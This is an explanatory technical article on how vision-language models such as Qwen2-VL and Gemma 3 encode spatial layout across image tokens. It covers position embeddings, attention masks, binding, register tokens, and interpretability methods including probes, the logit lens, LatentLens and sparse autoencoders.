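# How vision-language models spread spatial layout across image tokens, and how to study it

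## How a vision-language model holds a picture

A vision-language model is a neural network that takes in a picture and text and writes text in reply. People use these models to caption photographs, read scanned documents and answer questions about what a camera shows. One network turns the picture into vectors (lists of numbers), and a language model processes them together with the words of the question. These models have struggled with questions about where things are, and researchers have been studying their internals to find where they represent the layout of a scene. Experiments published in 2026 suggest that much of this information is spread across the vectors for the whole picture, including those for plain background.

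Much of *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision–Language Models* (Cui, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) uses pictures like a row of three coloured squares, red, green and blue from left to right. The prompt is an unfinished sentence, "The color of the square to the right of the green square is", and the model supplies the next word, which should be "blue".

### From pixels to image tokens

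One of the models they tested belongs to Qwen2-VL, a family of openly released models from Alibaba. It has three parts: a vision encoder, a small connecting network and a language model (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2024, *Qwen2-VL*). Most current vision-language models have the same three parts.

The three-squares picture measures 336 pixels on each side. The model cuts it into patches of 14 × 14 pixels, which makes 24 rows of 24 patches. The vision encoder, a network of about 675 million parameters, turns every patch into a vector. Its layers let each patch draw on all the others, so a vector that leaves the encoder may already reflect parts of the picture far from its own patch. The projector (also called a "connector" or "merger") then compresses each 2 × 2 block of neighbouring vectors into one vector of the length the language model takes as input. This produces a 12 × 12 grid of image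 tokens, or "visual tokens" in many papers, each standing for 28 × 28 pixels. The same arithmetic fits an example from Wang and colleagues, in which a picture of 224 × 224 pixels becomes 66 tokens, 64 for the picture and a marker at either end.

A language model works on a sequence, so the grid has to become a line. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding Isn't Knowing*, write out the usual rule, which runs row by row and counts from zero:

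index = row × width + column

In the 12 × 12 grid, each square covers 2 × 2 tokens, with a gap of two tokens between squares. If the row of squares sits in the centre, the red square has indices 61, 62, 73 and 74, the green one 65, 66, 77 and 78, and the blue one 69, 70, 81 and 82. The three squares take up 12 tokens, and the other 132 show only background. Two tokens that touch vertically in the picture are twelve places apart in the line. Tokens 71 and 72 are neighbours in the line but lie at opposite edges of the picture. The order of the line alone therefore does not preserve the two-dimensional arrangement, and the model needs another signal of position.

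The language model, or language backbone, does the rest of the processing. *Qwen2.5-VL*, the next generation of the family, works the same way. *A failure of Imagination* (2026) describes the patch vectors as entering the language model's context like the embedding of any other token.

Models differ in their token grids and in how much of the picture each token covers. The table shows the settings Cui and colleagues used for their synthetic pictures. The last column gives the share of three-squares questions each model answered correctly, where chance is one third.

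| Model | Grid of image tokens | Pixels per token | Tokens per square | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 12 × 12 | 28 × 28 | 2 × 2 | 100% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 12 × 12 | 28 × 28 | 2 × 2 | 100% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 12 × 12 | 32 × 32 | 2 × 2 | 100% |
| Gemma-3-4b | 16 × 16 | 56 × 56 | 3 × 3 | 98% |
| Pixtral-12B | 15 × 15 | 16 × 16 | 2 × 2 | 55% |

Gemma 3, Google's open model family, encodes an image as 64 × 64 patch vectors, then averages neighbouring vectors to reduce these 4,096 to 256, according to *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026). The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes another departure from the simple pipeline, in which the model also takes features from three intermediate levels of the vision encoder and adds them to the image tokens in the first three layers of the backbone. An experimenter who alters only the vectors entering the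 backbone therefore leaves these added features unchanged.

### Inside the language backbone

Each token, whether it stands for a patch or a word, has a vector that passes through all the layers. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this vector the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. At any depth, it is the sum of the token's starting vector and everything earlier layers have added. What a layer adds remains unless a later layer cancels it.

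Layers of two kinds do the adding. One kind (the MLP layer) works on each token separately. The other, attention, moves information between tokens, and it does so in three steps. For every token j it computes a value vector vⱼ from that token's residual stream. For a receiving token i it then forms a weighted average of these values,

rᵢ = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ vⱼ

where the weights Aᵢⱼ add up to one and depend on how well a "query" computed from token i matches a "key" computed from token j. Finally it transforms rᵢ and adds the result to token i's stream. Elhage and colleagues believe that a token's stream often reserves room for information about other tokens. If so, token 65 need not be only about the green pixels it came from. They worked mainly with toy text models of at most two attention layers, so for a large model with pictures this is a reason to check and no more than that.

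Most language backbones also restrict which tokens can pass information to which. *Rethinking Causal Mask Attention for Vision-Language Inference* (2025) gives the rule for a sequence of image tokens followed by text tokens. Before the matching scores become weights, the model adds a mask M to them:

Mᵢⱼ = 0 if j ≤ i, and −∞ otherwise

A score of minus infinity becomes a weight of zero, so a token can receive information only from itself and earlier tokens. In the backbone, token 0 in the top left corner receives nothing from the rest of the picture, while token 143 in the bottom right can receive information from all of it. The upper half of the red square (tokens 61 and 62) comes before every token of the blue square, so the backbone can't give it any information about the blue square. The lower half (tokens 73 and 74) comes after tokens 69 and 70 of the blue square, so it can receive information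 from those two. Any information in token 61 about the squares to its right must therefore have come from the vision encoder.

The same rule prevents image tokens from attending to a question placed after them. Their vectors are identical whether the question is about the right-hand neighbour or the left-hand one. The image tokens therefore have to encode the layout without any information about the question, and the later text tokens have to retrieve the relevant part.

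In *Ask Twice, Look Twice*, Abhinandan, Galeotti and colleagues (2026) measured how the order of the picture and the question affects image tokens in Qwen3-VL. They compared each image token with its counterpart from a run on the picture alone, using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way. With the question after the picture, the average similarity was 0.91, and they attribute the small shift to the system prompt, which comes before the picture. With the question first, the average fell to 0.86, and to 0.62 in the patches that changed most. Qwen3-VL-8B also did worse with the question first on NaturalBench, a visual question set with strict group scoring, where it scored 27.0%, compared with 35.1% with the picture first. Four of the five open models they tested showed the same loss, and Gemma-3-27B showed no reliable difference. Most developers recommend putting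 the picture first.

Some models relax the causal order. Gemma 3 lets image tokens attend to one another in both directions, as *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) notes, so the argument about token 61 does not apply to it. Its image tokens still cannot attend to a question that follows the picture. *PaliGemma* (2024) describes an earlier Google model that uses no attention mask across the picture and prompt, which lets image tokens "lookahead" at the task.

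### Binding

Suppose a model represents only that the picture contains red, green and blue, and that it has a left, a middle and a right square. All six orders of the three colours fit that description. To answer the question, the model must also represent which colour belongs to which place. Cognitive scientists call this binding. *Visual symbolic mechanisms* (Assouel, Campbell and Webb, 2025) gives the textbook example of a red square with a blue circle, which has the same features as a blue square with a red circle.

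Spatial questions require the model to use binding twice. The prompt names the reference square by its colour, so the model first needs the position bound to green. It then needs the colour bound to the position one step to the right. An error in either look-up produces a wrong answer, even if the vectors encode every colour and position.

*Understanding the Limits of Vision Language Models* (2024) contrasts two ways of coding a scene. A model could have a dedicated code for each combination of features, such as "red on the left". Six colours and three places would then take 18 codes, and two objects could never get mixed up, but the number of codes multiplies with every further feature. Or the model could reuse one code per colour and one per place, nine in all, and combine them as needed. This takes fewer codes and extends to new combinations, but codes from different objects can interfere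 when several objects are present. The paper infers from the mistakes of vision-language models that they use shared codes. *Binding Visual Features Point by Point* (Haputhanthri and Campbell, 2026) still describes persistent failures on scenes with several objects, and reports that fine-tuning models to point at objects by their coordinates eliminated the binding errors on the tasks it studied.

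Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing the Binding Problem*, turn the idea into a quantity. Let F be the list of features present in a scene and O the list of objects present, where an object is a particular combination of features. The binding information in a set of vectors Z is

I(O; Z) = H(O) − H(O | Z)

that is, the number of bits by which knowing Z reduces the uncertainty about which objects are there. For the three squares, someone who knew the features and nothing else would be short of log₂ 6, or about 2.6 bits.

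Huang and colleagues estimated how much information classifiers could recover from DINOv2-Large, a stand-alone vision encoder, using pictures that each held 18 of 64 possible coloured shapes. Of the 39.9 bits to recover, their best classifier recovered 48.5% from the encoder's single summary vector, and another classifier recovered 92.2% from the full set of patch vectors. Vision-language models generally pass on the full set, and this evidence suggests that is the right choice. However, the second classifier nearly always put its highest weight on the patch of the object in question, so the result is compatible with each object's features being stored together in one place. Huang and colleagues also caution that the model may never use information that a classifier can extract.

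### Two meanings of "distributed"

Researchers use "distributed representation" for two different things, and a good deal of confusion is possible between them.

The older use of "distributed" concerns the numbers inside one vector. Bau (2024), in *Geometry of Distributed Representations*, contrasts it with the "local" hypothesis that a single artificial neuron stands for a single concept. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) point out in *Toy Models of Superposition* that often no such neuron exists. A concept such as "red" then corresponds to a pattern over many numbers. Anthropic further divides this idea into composition (describing a thing by combining independent features) and superposition (packing more features into a vector than it has dimensions).

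In the other sense, information is distributed across the vectors of many image tokens, which carry it jointly. This is the sense that matters for the layout of a scene. Information can be distributed in one sense without the other. "Green" could be a pattern over thousands of numbers and still exist only in token 65, while a layout that no single token contains could be built from one readable number in each of the 144 tokens.

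In the second sense, many tokens may each hold a full copy of the same fact, or each may hold a fragment that reveals little on its own. Deleting one token may leave the answer unchanged in either case, so an unchanged answer doesn't show that the token held nothing. Telling copies from fragments requires both reading tokens separately and changing them in groups.

### The photographs and the scoring

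Squares on a blank canvas are easy to control but unlike the images users would send, so researchers often check their results on two sets of photographs. Both sets come from *What's "up" with vision-language models* (Kamath, Hessel and Chang, 2023).

What'sUp contains 820 photographs in 205 sets of four. Each set shows the same two objects in four different spatial relations. In 408 of the pictures, an object is on, under, left of or right of a table or chair. The other 412 show two household objects on a black tabletop, with one left of, right of, in front of or behind the other. Kamath and colleagues used a tripod and kept the lighting steady, so pictures in the same set differ in little besides the placement of the objects. COCO-spatial has 2,687 everyday scenes from COCO, a large collection of annotated photos. Each object in question appears only once and fills at least 3% of the picture,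 and the two candidate captions give opposite relations (left or right, above or below). The scenes are realistic and cluttered, but they don't come in matched sets.

Human annotators reached 100% on a sample of What'sUp and 97.3% on COCO-spatial. The best of the 18 models in the 2023 paper reached 47.8% and 71.0%, respectively, where guessing would give 25% and 50%. These scores are now too old to show much about how present models perform.

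Later papers adapt the What'sUp photographs, so the name does not always refer to the same pictures. Cui and colleagues needed three objects in a row, so they merged pairs of photographs into 1,074 composites, which can be used only for left and right relations. Liu and colleagues kept 614 of the original photographs and outlined every object in them.

Cui and colleagues also scored their tests on photographs more strictly. They asked each question twice, once with "to the left or to the right" and once with the options reversed, and counted the item as correct only if both answers were right. Random guessing then scores 25% on average (½ × ½). A model that always picks the first option scores zero, because it gets exactly one of the two versions right. But a model that always answers "left" would still score 50% on a balanced set, because it would get both versions right whenever left was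 the correct answer.

On COCO-spatial, the baseline score under the strict rule was 53% for Gemma-3-4b and 60% for Qwen2-VL-2B. Both are well above 25% but only 3 and 10 points above 50%. Pixtral-12B scored 90%, Qwen2-VL-7B 96.1% and Qwen3-VL-8B 98.6%. On the What'sUp composites, Qwen3-VL-8B reached 99.5%. The form of the question also affects scores. Pixtral correctly completed only 44% of open-ended sentences about the composites, but scored 97% under the strict rule when the prompt offered two options. The form of the question may also explain some of its weakness on the coloured squares.

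### Which models researchers have opened

Reading or replacing a model's internal vectors requires its weights, so the work concentrates on models that anyone can download: several generations of Qwen, Google's Gemma, Mistral's Pixtral, and LLaVA, an academic model. Most of those tested are small. Cui and colleagues covered five models of 2 to 12 billion parameters, while the largest Qwen3-VL has 235 billion. Liu and colleagues studied LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2.5-VL. On four-way questions about their What'sUp pictures, Qwen2.5-VL-7B was right 96.1% of the time and LLaVA-1.5-7B 24.8%, which is about what guessing would give. LLaVA-1.5-7B therefore shows little correct behaviour on these questions for experiments to explain.

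Nobody outside the companies that make closed frontier models has run these tests on them. An outside researcher can show a model three coloured squares and record its answer, but cannot read or replace its image tokens. Cui and colleagues list closed models and designs with fundamentally different vision encoders as unexplored.

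## How position enters the image tokens and spreads

The usual vision encoder, a vision transformer, needs a signal for each patch's position because shuffling the patches would otherwise not change the attention score between any two of them. Developers mostly supply this signal in one of two ways, and either can give patches in the same row or column something in common, regardless of what they show.

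Cui and colleagues trained linear probes (simple classifiers that read a property from a vector) to recognise an object's position from its own tokens. The probes also responded to background tokens in line with the object. Below, "strip" means a row, column or diagonal band of tokens running through an object.

### Absolute embeddings

LLaVA-1.5 and Gemma 3 use learned absolute position embeddings. Before the first layer, the encoder adds a learned vector e to the patch in row r and column c:

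x(r, c) → x(r, c) + e(r, c)

LLaVA-1.5-7B has 577 of these vectors, one for each patch in a 24 × 24 grid and one for a summary token. *Reading Images Like Texts* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) plots them so that similar vectors sit close together, and the grid's rows and columns are plainly visible in the plot.

Suppose the learned vectors have the form e(r, c) = a(r) + b(c). All patches in column 5 then share the component b(5). A probe for column 5 computes a weighted sum of the numbers in a vector, and the easiest weights to learn are those that pick out b(5). Even if the probe was trained only on patches of coloured squares, it will respond to the blank canvas above and below them, because those patches also contain b(5).

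In *How Vision Transformers Represent Position*, Mannes, Maturi and colleagues (2026) shuffled the learned position vectors among the patches of trained encoders. Neighbouring patches no longer had similar vectors, but a probe could still identify a patch's exact place almost every time because each place still had its own vector. The sharing along rows and columns therefore comes from training, since nothing in the design requires it.

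Mannes and colleagues looked for position information in four stand-alone encoders with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each vector as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. In their main model, 20 of the 3,840 features tracked position. Nearly all of them covered a band of one or two adjacent rows or columns, and together they tiled the grid. The bands stayed in the same place whether the picture showed cockatoos, a golf cart or a volcano. When the researchers switched off the row features, the fit (R²) of a row probe fell from 0.99 to 0.51, while that of a column probe hardly changed.

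The encoders also used these features to classify pictures. Swapping a patch's features with those of the patch at the same position in another picture lowered accuracy by at most 0.7 points, while swapping them between patches of one picture lowered it by 24 to 31 points more. The sum a(r) + b(c) describes these models well but incompletely, because the features did not hold all the information about position. When the researchers restored the part of each vector that the autoencoder had failed to reproduce, a probe could again find the exact position 57–93% of the time.

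### Rotary embeddings

The vision encoders of Qwen2-VL and Qwen2.5-VL add nothing to the patch vectors. They use two-dimensional rotary embeddings, which act inside every attention layer. The layer splits each query and key into pairs of numbers and treats each pair as an arrow in a plane. It rotates some arrows by an angle proportional to the patch's column and the others by an angle proportional to its row. With one pair for each direction, the matching score between patches i and j is

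score(i, j) = g cos(φ + (cᵢ − cⱼ)θ) + h cos(χ + (rᵢ − rⱼ)θ)

where θ is a fixed speed of rotation, and g, h, φ and χ depend on the content of the two patches. Only the column offset and the row offset appear in the formula. Real models sum many such terms at different speeds. The values are not rotated, so position affects only how much each patch takes from every other.

On a plain canvas the background patches all have the same content, so g, h, φ and χ are the same for all of them when they match against a given square. Attention exponentiates the scores, which turns the sum into a product:

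weight of j for i ∝ C(cᵢ − cⱼ) × R(rᵢ − rⱼ)

All background patches directly above and below the green square have the same column factor C for it. If an attention head (one of several attention operations that run in parallel in a layer) depends strongly on column offsets and only weakly on row offsets, the row factor R is nearly constant. Every patch in the column then takes in roughly the same amount of the green square's value vector, which produces a vertical strip.

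Mannes and colleagues found heads that specialise in this way. They turned off all rotations in the first six layers of four rotary encoders and restored them in the later layers. Of the heads that contributed most to rebuilding position, most favoured one direction. In one model, keeping a particular head's rotations off lowered a row probe's score by 5.2 points and a column probe's by 0.1. The researchers could not explain what these heads compute, so the account of how a strip forms remains plausible but unconfirmed.

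A rotary encoder with no tokens besides the patches cannot produce a position signal from an empty picture. All the patches have the same value vector, so any weighted average of them is that same vector. Any position signal in the background of a plain canvas must therefore start from the objects on it. With absolute embeddings, background patches have their coordinates even when the canvas is empty. The layer-by-layer measurements by Cui and colleagues fit both accounts. Strips are present from the start in Gemma 3, which uses absolute embeddings, and form over the first layers in Qwen2-VL, which uses rotary encoding.

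Offsets alone also don't determine where a patch sits in the whole picture. The edge of the picture seems to serve as the reference point. Early in the rotary encoders, row and column probes were 95–100% accurate for patches on the border and 14–56% accurate in the interior.

When Mannes and colleagues removed the position features from the absolute encoders near the start, spatial structure stayed low in all later layers. But the rotary encoders recovered 50–71% of the lost structure by the last layer after rotations were turned off for six layers. An experimenter who erases position at one depth of a rotary model therefore can't assume that it stays erased. All these encoders were fairly small, and none was part of a vision-language model, whose language backbone also applies its own position encoding.

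Strips can also run diagonally. When Cui and colleagues placed three squares along a diagonal, their probes for Qwen2-VL-7B responded along diagonal bands. If the model had an unrelated code for each row and each column, a probe for the middle square should respond to a cross made up of its row and column. We would expect a diagonal band if the vectors contain coordinates that change steadily across the picture. Squares on the falling diagonal differ in r + c, the row number plus the column number, and a linear probe that tracks this sum gives the same score to every patch with the same total. *Into the Rabbit Hull* (2025) reports a related change in a DINO vision encoder, where position takes up many dimensions in early layers and about two in the last ones.

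### Splitting a patch vector into parts

Kang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Mechanisms for Spatiotemporal Reasoning in Vision Language Models*, write the vector of the patch at place p as

x_p = s_p + Pψ(p) + ε_p

Here s_p is the content of the patch, ψ(p) is a list of numbers describing the place, P is a matrix that maps those numbers into the model's vector space, and ε_p is a remainder assumed to be small. The paper uses the formula to derive how an object's location could reach the word that names the object, as a vector called a spatial ID.

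Kang and colleagues consider the assumption very mild, because vision-language models have explicit position encodings. That argument works best for absolute embeddings, where the encoder adds a position vector at the input. Rotary encoding adds no such vector, and many layers of processing follow in both cases. For rotary models, they therefore built a substitute for ψ(p) from sines and cosines of the position at the rotary speeds. They then tested how well a linear map from position encodings could reproduce the spatial IDs. A map of rank 3, which can use only three independent directions, explained 85–90% of the variance in LLaVA-1.5-7B, LLaMA-3.2-Vision-11B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, compared with 46–61% for rank 2. The maps were evaluated on the same data used to fit them, and the spatial IDs are vectors on text tokens, so these results support the formula for image tokens only indirectly.

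*Bi-Orthogonal Factor Decomposition for Vision Transformers* (2026) gives a way to estimate the parts directly:

1. Average the vectors over all pictures and all places. This is the overall mean.
2. Average the vectors at one place over all pictures and subtract the overall mean. This is the position part for that place.
3. Subtract both from the vector in a particular picture. What is left is the content part.

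The paper applied this method to 5,000 photographs using two encoders. Probes could predict a patch's position from the whole vector almost perfectly in early layers and about 20% of the time in the last ones. From the content part, they did no better than chance. That chance-level result is reassuring but not surprising, since step 2 removes the average differences between positions that a linear probe would rely on.

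A patch's position part is the same in every picture. It can show that the patch is in column 5, but not whether a green square is there or whether that square is the second of three. On the square's own tokens, adding content to position is enough to bind green to its place. But if a background token holds information about the arrangement of a particular scene, attention must have put that information into the content or the remainder.

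An earlier paper, *Denoising Vision Transformers* (2024), describes an encoder's output as roughly f(x) + g(E) + h(x, E), where x is the picture, E is the position embeddings, and h captures interactions between the two. The paper aimed to remove g as an artefact. For the layout of a scene, h may be the most interesting term, but the assumption that ε_p is small largely excludes it. A strip in a probe's output could come from fixed coordinates, from information about the scene, or from both. To separate them, an experimenter needs pictures in which the same place has different ranks in the arrangement.

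### How attention could encode left and right

Li and colleagues worked out what an interaction term might look like in a rotary encoder. They reduced the problem to two objects, A and B, each a single patch with a four-number vector, and left out the step that turns scores into weights. If A is m columns to the left or right of B, the attention output for A is

left: α v_A + (β − γ sin(mθ)) v_B

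right: α v_A + (β + γ sin(mθ)) v_B

where v_A and v_B are the value vectors, and α, β and γ are the same in both cases. A's vector thus takes in some of B's content, in an amount that depends on which side B is on. The terms that distinguish left from right are equal and opposite. For "in front of" and "behind", which they treat as vertical offsets in the picture, the corresponding term comes from the other pair of numbers. The model should therefore be able to keep the two kinds of relation apart.

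One test in Qwen2.5-VL-7B used What'sUp's tabletop photographs of two objects, subtracting one object's average vector from the other's. The differences for left and right pointed in opposite directions, and those for front and behind lay along a separate axis. Removing the rotary encoding broke the pattern.

They also "erased" one object by replacing its vectors with those of the other. The average probability of the correct answer fell only from 0.909 to 0.858. They conclude that one object's vectors contain enough information to determine the relation. But the background tokens were still in place, so the answer could have come from them instead.

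The part of the signal that separates left from right is also weak. In Qwen2-VL's slowest-rotating pair of numbers, the sine terms for an object 50 patches to the left and one 50 patches to the right differ by only about 0.01. Li and colleagues sped up the slow rotations without retraining, and accuracy on the tabletop photographs rose from 53.2% to 58.3% for Qwen2-VL-2B and from 87.8% to 89.0% for the 7B model.

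### Two toy cases: thin and copied

Two toy cases use invented numbers to illustrate the difference between tokens that hold fragments and tokens that hold full copies.

In the thin case, each token holds a weak and noisy signal. Suppose the choice is between left and right, and each token's value lies on average half a standard deviation above zero for left and half below for right. If the noise is independent between tokens, the average of n tokens gives the right answer with probability

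accuracy = Φ(0.5 √n)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. One token gives 69%, and 16 tokens give 98%. Independence is doing a lot of work, because attention mixes tokens and probably makes their noise similar. With a correlation of 0.2 between tokens, 16 of them give only 84%, and no number of tokens would give more than 87%.

In the copied case, every token has a clear copy of the answer. If 48 tokens each add 0.05 to the margin by which the correct answer beats the wrong one, the margin is 2.4. In Qwen2-VL's 12 × 12 grid, 48 tokens form a strip four wide and twelve high, and a coloured square covers four of them. Reversing a token changes its contribution from +0.05 to −0.05, which lowers the margin by 0.1. Reversing the square's four tokens leaves a margin of 2.0, and the answer flips only after more than 24 reversals.

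| Test | Thin, 16 tokens | Copied, 48 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Probe one token | 69% correct | Nearly always correct |
| Probe the average of all | 98% correct | Nearly always correct |
| Reverse 4 tokens | 84% correct | Margin 2.0, same answer |
| Reverse most tokens | 12 reversed: 16% correct | 25 reversed: margin −0.1, answer flips |
| Remove 4 tokens | 96% correct | Margin 2.2, same answer |
| Remove all but one | 69% correct | Margin 0.05, same answer |

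Cui and colleagues found that swapping only the squares' own tokens did not reliably change the answer, which is consistent with either case. Probing single tokens is the best way to tell the two cases apart, and removing nearly everything also helps.

Both cases assume that the model gives every token equal weight. If it instead used only the four tokens of the square, each contributing 0.6, reversing those four would turn the margin from 2.4 to −2.4, even though a probe would still find copies in the other 44. An experimenter therefore needs swaps of different sizes to find out which copies the model uses.

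### Register tokens

Background patches can also come to hold information about the whole picture through a process that depends little on row or column position. In *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) noticed that a few tokens in large vision encoders had vectors about ten times as long as the rest. In a large DINOv2 model, these made up about 2.4% of all tokens. They tended to appear where a patch closely resembled its neighbours, as in a uniform background.

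These outliers had lost much of their local information. A probe correctly identified the position of an ordinary token 41.7% of the time, compared with 22.8% for an outlier. But a single outlier was often far better for recognising what the picture showed. On a set of car photographs, a classifier was right 85.2% of the time using one outlier token and 10.8% using one ordinary token. Darcet and colleagues infer that large encoders reuse uninformative patches to store global information. When they trained encoders with a few extra blank tokens, which they called registers, the outliers disappeared from the image tokens.

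In *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025), Jiang, Dravid and colleagues traced the outliers in one encoder to fewer than ten neurons. They could move an outlier to any patch, or into an added blank token, by copying those neurons' highest activation there and setting their activations to zero elsewhere. When they silenced the neurons without moving the outlier, the encoder's accuracy at classifying images fell by about 20%, so it needs this storage somewhere.

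Register-like patches are few and scattered, hold mostly image content, and are poor sources of positional information. Strips contain many tokens in regular lines, and probes can recover position from them. The separation isn't perfect, since Mannes and colleagues found that DINOv3's trained registers contributed about four-fifths of its early spatial structure. Trained registers are now the standard remedy for outliers, though *Vision Transformers Need Separated Local and Global Information Processing* (2026) cautions that they may not be enough in larger models.

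A plain canvas has many uniform patches where outliers could form, and swapping a whole strip also swaps any outliers inside it. Comparing vector lengths is an easy way to check for outliers, but the result depends on the cutoff. *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (2026) counts the longest 2% of vectors in each model as outliers, so some tokens count as outliers even in a model where none stand apart from the rest.

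## Reading image tokens one at a time

The most direct way to study an image token is to decode its vector without looking at any other token. Linear probes can do this, but a researcher must first choose a property and label examples of it. Two other kinds of methods need no labels. One translates the vector into words, and the other splits it into parts that a researcher then tries to name.

### The logit lens

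A language backbone ends in an output layer, a matrix with one row for every entry in the model's vocabulary (a word or a piece of a word). The model normally applies this matrix to the last layer's vectors to choose the next word. The logit lens applies it to a vector from any layer:

1. Take the vector h(k) of image token k at some layer.
2. Multiply it by the output matrix W, which gives one score (a "logit") for each vocabulary entry.
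3. Sort the entries by score, or convert the scores into probabilities with a softmax. *Logit Lens Supervision for Patch-Level Explanations in Vision-Language Models* (2026) does the latter to link patches to words such as "cat" and "bottle".

Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Unused*, use ranks. The rank of entry v for token k is one more than the number of entries that score higher:

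rank(k, v) = 1 + |{u : [W h(k)]ᵤ > [W h(k)]ᵥ}|

They sampled five tokens from the part of a photograph that shows a plate, and decoded them at every layer of LLaVA-1.6-7B. The top-ranked words were uninformative in the early layers, but from the middle layers on they were "plate", "white" and "round". For a hat and a bowl, the object's name appeared in the earliest layers, and "red" and "glass" appeared later.

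The top word is often much less useful. In *When Language Overwrites Vision* (2026), patches decoded at layers 26–28 mostly gave commas, articles and prepositions. Removing a component common to text in general produced words like "bench" and "refrigerator". *Revisit What You See* (2025) used scores from image tokens to guide the model's writing. When the scores covered the full vocabulary, the model repeated one token endlessly. Limiting them to words plausible in the context prevented this.

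Part of the problem is that the logit lens assumes intermediate vectors lie in the same space as the output vocabulary. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of interpretability methods, calls this the main limitation of the approach. Another part is that the output layer predicts the next word, which may differ from what a token represents. So on a patch showing the printed word "couch", the logit lens can return "es" or "potato".

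### Comparing words with their rivals

Veikherman and colleagues avoid much of this noise by ranking a word only against its competitors. Their score for a token is the share of competing entries that rank below the best-ranked spelling of the target. Suppose "green" ranks 300th on a token, behind a lot of punctuation, and 38 of the 40 spellings of other colours rank lower. The score is 38/40, or 0.95, even though "green" would not appear in a list of top words.

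They average this score over the tokens inside an object's outline or bounding box and use a small classifier to combine the averages from all layers. The table gives the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a readout scores a randomly chosen true attribute above a randomly chosen false one. Random guessing gives 0.5. The second row uses the highest probability the logit lens assigns to the word at any layer, and the third uses linear classifiers trained on the full vectors.

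| Readout | LLaVA-1.6-7B: colour | Material | Shape | Qwen2.5-VL-7B: colour | Material | Shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank against competitors | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| Highest probability | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.64 | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| Trained classifiers | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.86 |

Taking the highest-scoring token in the region, instead of averaging, lowered the result for colour in LLaVA from 0.96 to 0.56 on the development data. This is probably because a single stray token can give a wrong colour a high score. So even for colour, the most reliable version of the readout pools many tokens, though it still decodes each one separately.

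A word that decodes well may also be of little use for steering the model's behaviour. *Line of Sight* (Rajaram, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2025) added the difference between the output-layer vectors for two object names to the image tokens of LLaVA-NeXT. This changed the model's descriptions no more effectively than adding random vectors. Adding the difference between the average image-token vectors of two kinds of object worked far better. For example, steering towards "pizza" in this way made the model describe a picture of hay bales on a farm as a picnic scene.

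### LatentLens

The logit lens compares every vector with the same fixed list of output vectors. Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *LATENTLENS*, argue that the natural comparison is with words as the language model represents them in the middle of a sentence. Their method works as follows:

1. Run about three million short picture descriptions through the language model, and store the vectors of their tokens at eight layers, with at most 20 contexts per vocabulary entry at each layer.
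2. Take an image token's vector at any layer and compute its cosine similarity to all the stored vectors.
3. Return the closest matches, each with its sentence. A patch of a tower, for example, might match "clocks" in "stone tower with gold clocks".

They tested 15 models. Nine were their own combinations of three language models (OLMo-7B, Qwen2-7B and LLaMA3-8B) with three vision encoders (CLIP, SigLIP and DINOv2). In these, they trained only the connector between the vision encoder and the language model, and they examined nine depths, from the input to the last layers. The other six were existing models of 7 to 72 billion parameters, including LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen2-VL-7B.

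GPT-5 judged whether any of the five closest words fitted the patch. On average across models and layers, it judged 68% of image tokens interpretable with LatentLens, 24% with the logit lens, and 32% with a third method that compares image tokens with the model's input word vectors. The logit lens did worst in early layers, where it stayed below 25% in all nine combinations, but it reached 60–80% in late layers of the OLMo models.

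The comparison between methods is fair because the same judge scored all three, but the standard is lenient. Only one word out of five had to fit, and the judge saw the token's patch together with its eight neighbours. Words that described something elsewhere in the picture also counted, and they made up 11–15% of the interpretations in the nine combinations. Some may show that a token holds information about distant parts of the scene, but in a cluttered photograph an unrelated word can easily match something by chance. After only 100 training steps, when the connector had learned very little, the judge still accepted about 12% of tokens.

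Results for the existing models ranged from 86% for Molmo-7B-D to 33–35% for Qwen2.5-VL-32B and LLaVA-NeXT-34B. In a November 2026 update, Krojer and colleagues traced the sharpest drops to "hub neighbours", a few stored text vectors that were closest to most image tokens regardless of the image. Rescaling each dimension of the vectors by its own mean and spread removed the hubs, and interpretability in the affected models stayed at roughly 50–80% in all layers.

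Krojer and colleagues also recorded which layer the closest text vectors came from. Image tokens at the input usually resembled words from the middle layers rather than words at the input, which the model has not yet processed in context. Most matches for these tokens came from layer 8 with OLMo-7B and SigLIP, and from layer 16 with Qwen2-7B and SigLIP. They call this the Mid-Layer Leap, and all six existing models showed it too.

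Their explanation is that the vision encoder has already mixed context into the patches, as the first layers of a language model do for words. In the nine combinations, image tokens often kept a cosine similarity above 0.8 to their own input vectors through the middle layers, while text tokens often fell below 0.4 by layer 4. But an image token's resemblance to mid-sentence words doesn't show what context it has taken in.

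### Sparse autoencoders on single tokens

Sparse autoencoders, which Mannes and colleagues used to find position features, do not depend on the vocabulary. In its basic form, a sparse autoencoder computes

f(x) = ReLU(W₁x + b₁)

x̂ = W₂f(x) + b₂

where x is the vector of one token, f(x) is a long list of feature strengths, ReLU sets negative values to zero, and x̂ is the reconstruction. Each column of W₂ is the direction of one feature. Training minimises

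‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ(x)

so the network has to reproduce the vector while keeping most features at or near zero. It receives one token at a time. It can therefore find a feature for "second of three" only if the model has already written that fact into a single token's vector.

Rajaram and colleagues trained autoencoders on randomly sampled image and text tokens from five layers of LLaVA-NeXT. Each autoencoder had about 32,000 features, with an average of five active per token. When the researchers replaced all the image tokens at one layer with their reconstructions, accuracy on three question sets fell only slightly. None of the three focuses on layout, so the small loss doesn't show that the features preserve it. The researchers could also change the model's descriptions by switching on features. When they switched on a water feature in every image token, the model described a cannon on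 dry land as having a moat.

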